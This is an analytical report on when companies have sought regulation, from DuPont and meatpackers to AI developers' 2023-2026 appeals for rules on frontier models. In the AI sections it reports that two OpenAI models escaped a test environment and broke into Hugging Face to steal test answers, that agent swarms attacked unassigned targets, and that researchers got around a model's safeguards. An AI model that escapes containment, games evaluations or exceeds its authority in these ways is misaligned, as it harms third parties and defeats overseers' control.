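Profit alone doesn't explain when DuPont came to support regulation. The company had identified several CFC substitutes by the late 1970s, yet it fought regulation in 1980 and then stopped funding research on them. Between then and 1986, the science and politics changed, but DuPont did not discover that the substitutes could be profitable. By 1986 its environmental manager thought strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and DuPont knew from experience that rules binding only American firms would shift sales to European companies. A treaty was better for DuPont, especially if it allowed a slow transition. The company wanted 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted 10.

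Another common explanation is that DuPont's patents on CFCs were expiring. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this had not influenced them, but that is weak evidence because they had an incentive to say so. The substitutes would have been attractive with or without the patents. The best explanation is that DuPont changed its position because of the threat of regulation and could afford to do so because of the substitutes.

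In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. But DuPont had been planning to do without CFCs for two years, and its executives knew that the new findings would speed up the ozone treaty's timetable. The announcement was therefore fairly weak as a costly signal of sincerity, and more useful as evidence that substitutes were practical. The head of the EPA said so publicly, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

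DuPont then lost control of the regulation it had helped to start. The United States moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995, as DuPont had encouraged. But Congress also taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted a group of substitutes with which DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand. Electronics companies, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or found ways to avoid cleaning them. Maxwell and Briscoe judge that the large chemical companies still gained overall, at the expense of small producers, particularly in developing countries.

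### Meatpackers, electric utilities and toymakers

In the late nineteenth century a few Chicago companies, including Armour and Swift, dominated the American meat trade. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the 1891 inspection law partly to their rivals, local slaughterhouses that were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago. The packers also had a reason to want inspection, because European countries had banned American pork over fears of disease and an official seal could help reopen those markets.

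The scandal that led to the more famous law of 1906 began that February, when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants. Meat sales fell, and a senator proposed strict inspection at the packers' expense. *Playing the Defense* (Newman 2024) shows that the packers did not start this campaign but worked hard to change its result. Their representative told Congress that they had "no objection" to as many inspectors as it liked, provided they did not have to pay. He also asked it to inspect smaller firms that had escaped the earlier law. The packers got both by the end of June.

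The number of packers trading across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth to over 9 percent. Newman attributes much of this to sanitary rules that large, modern plants could meet easily and small ones could not. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it, because they compare only the years before and after the law, and other things changed in that time too. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which favors free markets, and acknowledges that other historians see the law as a real gain for the public.

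Electric companies asked for regulation without a national scandal to prompt them. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, proposed that state commissions set the industry's prices. In return, each company would get the exclusive right to serve its area. At the time, city councils could license several competing companies or build their own power plants. Wisconsin and New York created commissions in 1907, and most other states followed within about a decade.

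In *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978), the economist Gregg Jarrell found that the states that created these commissions early had lower prices and profits beforehand than the states that regulated later. Both then rose relative to the later states. If the commissions had been created to protect customers, the states with the highest prices should have acted first. Jarrell concluded that the early commissions mainly served the companies by protecting them from competition. Early and late states also differed in other ways, but the relative rise in prices is hard to explain if the purpose was to make electricity cheaper.

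Toymakers asked for rules because they had lost their customers' trust. In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, recalled some 20 million toys because of lead paint and small magnets that children could swallow. Within weeks the industry's trade association asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in the summer of 2008 with a handful of votes against it. The law set strict limits on lead and required companies to have a third-party laboratory test their children's products.

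Mattel, whose recalls had helped to bring about the law, was among the companies best placed to comply with it. The law let manufacturers test toys in their own laboratories instead of outside ones if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that the laboratories had enough protection from pressure by management, and in 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's. Small toymakers had no such laboratories and had to spread the cost of each outside test over far fewer toys. After protests from people who made toys by hand, Congress loosened the rules for small producers in 2011.

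### Requests that failed or rebounded

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. A year earlier the public had learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook later ran advertisements asking Congress to update internet regulation. Over the next five years Congress passed no general privacy law.

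Zuckerberg had asked for rules that applied to everyone, but in the United States the government took action against Facebook itself. The Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in July 2019 for breaking earlier privacy promises, and in December 2020 sued to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The European Union did write broad new laws in 2022, but it aimed their strictest rules at a handful of very large platforms, including Facebook. In 2025 it fined the company, by then called Meta, €200 million under one of these laws.

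The cryptocurrency exchange FTX came closer to getting the law it wanted. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave millions of dollars to political candidates and in 2022 supported a Senate bill that would have put trading in assets such as Bitcoin under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Many others in the industry objected because they thought the bill could outlaw some of FTX's competitors, the exchanges that run as software without a central operator. In November 2022 FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. The bill never reached a vote, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. A proposal that depends heavily on one sponsor can fail because that sponsor is discredited, whatever the proposal's merits.

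Coinbase, another exchange, asked a regulator instead of Congress. In July 2022 it petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for rules on which digital assets counted as securities and how companies could trade them legally. After nine months without an answer, it went to court to demand one. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for operating an unregistered exchange, and in December it rejected the petition. An appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the agency had not explained its refusal adequately, but did not order it to write rules. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase a month later, after a new president had changed the agency's leadership. Coinbase wanted clearer permission to do business, whereas an AI developer seeking a slowdown would be asking for a restriction, but the case shows that an agency can sue a company that has asked it for a general rule.

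### Why the successes are a biased sample

Historians and economists write more about requests that produced a law than about those that produced nothing. Suppose 100 companies ask for a rule and 10 get one. If researchers study 8 of the successes and 4 of the failures, two-thirds of the published cases will be successes, although only one in ten requests succeeded. Nobody has a full list of such requests, so nobody knows how often they succeed.

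Scholars' definitions add to the problem. Newman counts a law as cronyism, meaning a favor to special interests at the public's expense, only if the company that lobbied for it gained. Studies that use such a definition can show how companies profit from regulation but not how often they try and fail. The results also depend on when a study is done. When McDaniel and Malone published their article in 2005, Philip Morris had been asking for regulation for five years without getting it, so anyone counting cases that year would have listed it as a failure.

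The next table sets the successes beside the failures. Its entries are rough judgments.

| Request | Time until a rule | Could the firm comply cheaply? | Scandal or alarming discovery | Existing regulator | Campaigners in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 9 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most |
| DuPont | 1 year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meatpackers, 1906 | 4 months after the scandal | Yes | Yes | Yes | They wanted a tougher law |
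| Electric utilities | 9 years for the first states | Yes | Local ones | Seldom | Some |
| Toymakers | About 1 year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook | No general US law | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Few |
| FTX | No rule | Yes | Yes, but it ruined the sponsor | Yes | Few |
| Coinbase | No rule from its petition | Unclear | Not one that helped | Yes, but hostile | Few |

Facebook had both a scandal and an existing regulator and still failed, so those were clearly not enough. Support from campaigners better distinguishes the firms that succeeded from those that failed. Campaigners gave Philip Morris and DuPont credibility that neither company had alone, as Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists would predict. Every successful firm could also do business comfortably under the rule. DuPont had other chemicals to sell, Philip Morris kept selling its existing brands, and the big packers already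 had modern plants. But these patterns are only suggestive, because they come from eight cases chosen for being well known.

How quickly the rules came depended heavily on whether the public was alarmed. The three quickest followed *The Jungle*, the ozone hole and the toy recalls. In all three cases the alarm was about the companies' own products, and none of the companies had set out to create it. Philip Morris had no comparable event after 2000 and had to wait for the politics to change.

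An AI developer asking for a slowdown would have support from campaigners and might benefit from public alarm. But it would find it harder than DuPont did to offer a substitute. DuPont could tell customers that their refrigerators would still work, while an AI developer has no equivalent product to offer companies that are waiting for a more capable model.

### Did any of these rules slow an industry down?

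Most of these regulations were not meant to slow an industry down. The meat and toy laws set safety standards, and the electricity commissions controlled prices and competition. The Montreal Protocol made companies develop new chemicals faster than they would have otherwise. Barker adds an older example, the federal regulation of railroads in 1887, which dealt with freight charges. Railroad executives came to support it once they thought it inevitable. Research moratoria come closer to a slowdown, but scientists themselves began the best-known ones.

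The tobacco law is the exception, because it requires companies to get the FDA's permission before they sell a new product. Most companies took a shortcut by trying to show that their product was substantially equivalent to one on sale in February 2007. They had filed 3,788 such claims by January 2013. *New Tobacco Products* (2013), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, found that by late June the FDA had made final decisions on six of them, approving two and rejecting four.

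Companies had filed 3,165 of these claims before a March 2011 deadline, so they could sell those products while they waited. The other 623 products needed approval before they could be sold, and almost all were still waiting for it. So the law delayed new products from every company, as an industry-wide slowdown in AI would have to.

However, nobody had planned a delay that long, and it did not last. The FDA had to hire and train staff for work it had never done, and many claims arrived incomplete. It had enough money, having spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected in industry fees. By a later count, the FDA had resolved 93 percent of more than 2,500 claims for products that needed approval before sale, and had cleared 601 of them. A similar law for AI would leave existing models on the market and hold up their successors while the agency reviewed them. That could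 slow the whole industry for a few years if the agency started from nothing, then much less as it gained experience. During the delay, the company with the best existing model would have the most to gain.

Approval rules also do little to slow companies that ignore them. The FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016. Ten years later, subsidiaries of R.J. Reynolds and of Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, were challenging its approval rule in court. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, they complained that the agency missed its legal deadlines and delayed their products by years while illegal Chinese ones flooded the market. "It should be an even playing field," Altria's chief executive, Sal Mancuso, told Rogelberg (2026) in *Altria CEO says 'responsibility needs to be at the heart' of business*. Philip Morris had spent nine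 years asking for FDA regulation, and Altria was now losing sales to competitors that had never applied for approval.

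## Have public warnings and requests for regulation led to binding AI rules?

AI developers have been asking Washington for rules since 2023, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting the training or release of frontier models. They have waited less than half as long as Philip Morris did. Some American states and the European Union had adopted binding rules, mainly on testing and disclosure, and the White House had collected voluntary promises.

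### The first requests, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause, with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause on their own, but no government imposed one.

Sam Altman made a more specific request in May. According to Lucy's *AI industry split over OpenAI’s call for regulation*, he proposed licensing and testing requirements to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, while Christina Montgomery of IBM suggested regulating only specific uses of the technology. Voters seemed receptive to regulation. In a June 2023 poll cited by Time, 57 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans agreed that the government should heavily regulate AI development.

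Technology executives loosely endorsed AI regulation at a closed-door Senate meeting in September 2023, but Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported little consensus on what it would look like. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the same month that Congress understood too little about AI to do more good than harm.

The executive branch moved faster. In July 2023 President Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies, and in October Biden issued an executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to make developers report on their most powerful models. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, members at a House hearing in March 2024 complained that the White House had overreached, but agreed with the witnesses that Congress had failed to regulate AI and had left the job to the executive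 and the states. President Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. It had lasted about fifteen months and had never required developers to delay a model.

In a May 2024 report, a bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Fortune (2024) complained that a year of work had produced no proposal for regulation, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said there was little follow-up. A month after the report, ABC 17 News' *Washington is waking up to AI’s risks about three years too late* noted that Congress had not passed any bill on AI. Fortune also described an ambitious state bill that collapsed partly because opponents thought the federal government should take the lead.

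In May 2025, AI leaders including Altman testified before the Senate again, this time arguing for light-touch regulation. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, told the hearing that "standards is a code word for regulation". The industry's change of position gave senators who had attended both hearings some reason to doubt that it would stand by a future request for strict rules.

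Anthropic had more success in the states. Amodei says the company helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents, but they do not hold back any model. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so stricter laws might have missed them. The state laws are the clearest examples of an AI developer supporting binding rules and getting them, although legislators and campaigners wanted them too.

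The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Developers' warnings cannot explain the law's existence, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The warnings may have influenced its rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators settled in 2023.

### Three requests in two months

In April 2026, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* said the executives' plans for governing AI might come to nothing because Congress had so often stalled on privacy and social media. Developers made three public requests that summer, each for something different.

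On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the essay that explained why one company's pause would achieve little. Anthropic also disclosed in it that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, to show outsiders how fast development was moving. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development.

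The essay proposed no particular law, and no government adopted its idea. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the essay gave few specifics beyond a loose comparison with missile treaties and a promise to convene governments, researchers and rivals in the coming months. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and that a slowdown had no chance. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, linked the essay to the 2023 pause campaign and disputed that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system.

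Six days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency. He called for compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) power to ground unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted Trump's recent executive order on AI to go further. Anthropic published a draft proposal for legislation with the essay and promised substantial money to support its policy proposals.

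The administration did restrict models that summer, but one company at a time. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Officials were reacting to what those models could do in cyberattacks. Neither measure bound other developers or gave the government the general power that Amodei had described.

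By July the heads of three rival companies had each published a plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared them. All three wanted outside testing of frontier models, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

| Author | Model for the new body | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | The FAA | A federal agency could block a release from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body would start with voluntary reviews that could become compulsory |
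| Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A forum led by the United States would certify companies and countries |

Kingdon's work on policy windows suggests that this disagreement mattered, because a window can close when no single proposal emerges. A legislator who wanted to grant the industry's request would have had to choose among a regulator, a club and a treaty organization.

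The third request was the employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed it. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

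The statement also came after OpenAI disclosed, earlier in July, that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The closest thing to an official response was modest and came in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is a form of international cooperation, but nothing in the public record connects it to the employees' request.

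### September 12 and Washington's reply

In the second week of September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) credited the resignation with bringing the safety debate to the general public. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically accelerated progress since about the start of summer, and in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models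 of that time could not deceive people or act in the world in any coherent way, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. By 2026 they had plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, separately called for a national law that would require testing and allow the most advanced models to be blocked if they proved unsafe.

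Three rivals responded the same day. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide appeals, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

On Sunday, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. On Monday, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium and said the companies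 did not need Congress to slow down. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but first he wanted a summit between the president, congressional leaders and the companies.

Democrats wanted to act on AI but had not agreed how. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) lists proposals ranging from a new Senate committee with subpoena power to a ban on superintelligence carrying prison terms of up to 20 years. Basu thought the gulf between Trump and the Democrats made a consensus on federal regulation almost unimaginable in 2026 and probably until early 2029. Political pressure might still produce narrow bipartisan measures, but those would have to survive Trump's veto.

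Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that week, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Congress had acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when the damage was already visible. The developers were asking legislators to act before any disaster had happened, and the incident they cited had injured nobody.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman would welcome federal standards but thought OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for new legislation. He was probably right, but his position also made it easier for Johnson to say that Congress had no need to hurry.

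### The White House accord

Johnson got his summit on September 29. After lunch at the White House, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

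- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why the companies deserved to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The text left open the possibility that the measures would become law later. Companies could satisfy all four layers without training or releasing anything more slowly.

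The third layer slightly resembles Amodei's plan, although the accord did not promise the outside auditor the employee-like access he wanted. He later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own, but on the day he told reporters that it was only "a start". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, by contrast, presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

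The accord may have made a law less likely in the short run by giving Johnson voluntary promises to cite. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes him outside the White House that afternoon, praising the industry's principles and declining to commit to any legislation.

On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The bill would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards and early access to new models. Cruz objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted federal standards to also address the growing patchwork of state laws. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest share sales in history would restrain themselves.

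Cruz did not reject all regulation, however. He said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote that day that the government should require testing before release. Even negotiating over such a bill was a considerable change for Cruz, a committee chairman who had called standards a code word for regulation sixteen months earlier.

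### The elections and the second appeal

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Reuters reported that Trump told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

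On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the developers renewed their calls for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from a general plan to an outline for a federal statute, including speed limits on AI that builds AI. He still considered stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis supported a global pact proposed by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, under which humans would always keep control of AI.

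On December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI leaders beg* that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, repeated his accusation of regulatory capture.

Eleven weeks is too short to show that the appeals have failed. Even the meatpacking law of 1906, which passed unusually quickly, took about four months, and an election campaign took up much of the eleven weeks in 2026. But Amodei described a danger that could arrive within 6 to 12 months of September. If he is right, a law passed in late 2027 would be a political success but would come too late. The longer record is less encouraging, because Congress has still not enacted the licensing Altman proposed three and a half years ago.

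### How much did one developer add?

Measuring Anthropic's influence would require knowing what governments would have done if the company had kept quiet, which nobody can observe. Employees, a former researcher, the victims of break-ins and worried voters were also pressing for action at the time, so a government response that followed Amodei's essay may have had other causes.

Dates can at least rule some things out. Much of the activity in Congress had started before September 12.

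| Date in 2026 | Response | Could the September essay have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| By September 3 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar push for a ban on superintelligence | No |
| By September 10 | Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in | No |
| By September 11 | Thune and Klobuchar's testing bill is at an impasse, and House members urge Johnson to stay in session | No |
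| September 13 | Johnson calls for a summit | Yes, but others were already pressing him |
| By September 14 | Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate, calls for a slowdown | Yes, and he said so |
| September 29 | The companies sign the accord, and Warner brings his bill to the floor | Partly |

Anthropic's statements in June could have helped prompt the earlier responses. Hawley's investigation was about the break-in, however, so the break-in is its more obvious cause.

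The best direct evidence is Rogers, a Trump ally running in Michigan, who said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". He took a political risk by disagreeing with the president. But a candidate in a swing state had good reasons to worry about AI that September regardless of what Amodei wrote, and would look better crediting an expert than a poll. Rogers also had no vote in the Senate at the time.

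The effect on other developers looks stronger. Altman and Musk both named Amodei when they endorsed his position, and Altman adopted the evaluator plan within hours. But the companies' earlier positions could also explain the speed. Three of the four had already called for outside testing by July, and the day before the essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's endorsement was the most surprising, though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers. Berkowitz suggested that all the developers wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms they had not chosen.

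Amodei may therefore have changed his rivals' expectations more than their opinions. At the middle level of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so a public statement can change what several firms do at once, even if none of them learns anything new about AI. If so, officials who heard four companies agree on September 12 were not hearing four independent judgments.

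Anthropic's share of the credit may not have a single value, because a warning and an incident can make each other more effective. The following invented numbers illustrate this with a government's chance of obtaining an accord from the industry.

| | No serious incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| No warning from a chief executive | 5% | 40% |
| Warning from a chief executive | 10% | 70% |

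Here a warning adds 5 percentage points in quiet times and 30 after an incident, so an essay's effect would depend heavily on when it was published.

The events of 2026 fit this pattern loosely. The June essays came before the Hugging Face break-in became public, and no accord or federal law followed them that month. The September essay came after the break-in, and the accord followed 17 days later. No period had an incident without a warning. The weeks between the break-in and September 12 come closest, but "Pacing the Frontier" appeared midway through them. An election was also closer in September than in June, which could account for much of the difference.

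Better evidence may still appear. Drafts of the accord would show whether the clause on outside auditors came from Anthropic, another company or the White House. Researchers could compare the Thune and Klobuchar bill with Anthropic's June proposal, although ideas about testing had circulated in the Senate since Altman's testimony. They could also record when each member of Congress first called for binding rules. They would need exact dates, because Coxon's warning and Amodei's essay came only days apart.

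An experiment could test whether the messenger matters by showing legislative staff the same warning, attributed at random to Amodei, a researcher who had resigned, or a university professor. It would measure opinions rather than votes, but it would separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the news, which is impossible with the events of September. The comparison with a researcher who had resigned is especially relevant because Coxon had criticized Anthropic as well as OpenAI. If his resignation drew more public attention than Anthropic's June essays, as Berkowitz's account implies, then some of the pressure that seems to have come from the company came from someone who had left it in protest.

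## What happened when a developer disclosed a dangerous capability?

Anthropic gave officials arguments in its 2026 essays, but in its April announcement it made a claim that outsiders could partly check. Within three months, federal officials had restricted new models from two companies. No other episode comes as close to testing whether one developer's evidence can slow its rivals. Anthropic, however, asked for help in fixing software and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. It did not present the announcement as such a test.

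### What Anthropic disclosed in April

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

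Anthropic released the model only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

In signaling models, this was closer to verifiable disclosure than to cheap talk. The software's maintainers had already repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, so other experts could examine them. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that kept the details secret but would let it prove later what it had known. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, endorsed the project the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The announcement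 was also excellent publicity for a company that sells coding tools, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, but officials could see that the flaws were real without trusting those motives.

Regulators had almost no power to act on what they saw. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out later in April that no regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. In March, the Trump administration had published a policy framework that tried to override state rules and discourage Congress from overseeing frontier AI development.

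The visible response from banks and governments was mostly to start using Mythos. JPMorganChase joined the project to search for weaknesses in its own defenses, and by June many allied governments were relying on the model to find flaws in critical systems. In Washington, Anthropic worked on a policy response with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the security agencies. By its account, it had been doing this for ten weeks by June 30, so the work began around April 21, two weeks after the announcement.

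### The order that Trump shelved and then signed

By late May the White House had drafted an executive order and invited leading AI executives to a signing. It then abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Officials were fighting over how strict and compulsory the program should be.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the draft. The final order cut the maximum time the government gets with a new model before its release to partners from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who had to be consulted. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a critical assessment on the forum LessWrong, called the shorter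 period a very small concession and the order a surprising defeat for David Sacks and others who wanted faster development.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the review in steps:

- Agencies build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
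- The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step depends on the developer's cooperation, and by its own terms the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. It covers only cyberattacks, one of the four dangers for which Amodei wanted mandatory testing.

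The total delay could be longer than 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explained that the public usually gets a model only after the partners have had it for a while. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* noted that the order sets no time limit on the partner phase and no criteria for choosing partners. In principle, a developer and the government could keep a model from the public indefinitely. The article also warned that leading companies could use their status as trusted partners to entrench themselves, much as Salop and Scheffman's theory would predict.

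Despite its disclaimer about licensing, the order began setting up a government test that a licensing system would need. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* called this test the "scaffolding" for a compulsory regime, because a regulator cannot block dangerous models without a way to recognize them.

### The directive of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the general public got Fable 5, which had strong ones. The next day Amodei published the essay in which he asked for a federal power to block dangerous models.

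At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to have a license to give any foreign national, including foreign members of its own staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer.

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that a particular export now requires a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform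 Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on products that could end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

This was a new use of export law. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers it learns in training), as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that foreigners' use of software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. That objection would also matter for any attempt to use the same law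 against the whole industry.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the government restricted the model. That made its warning more credible than one from an ordinary competitor, although Amazon also sells its own AI models.

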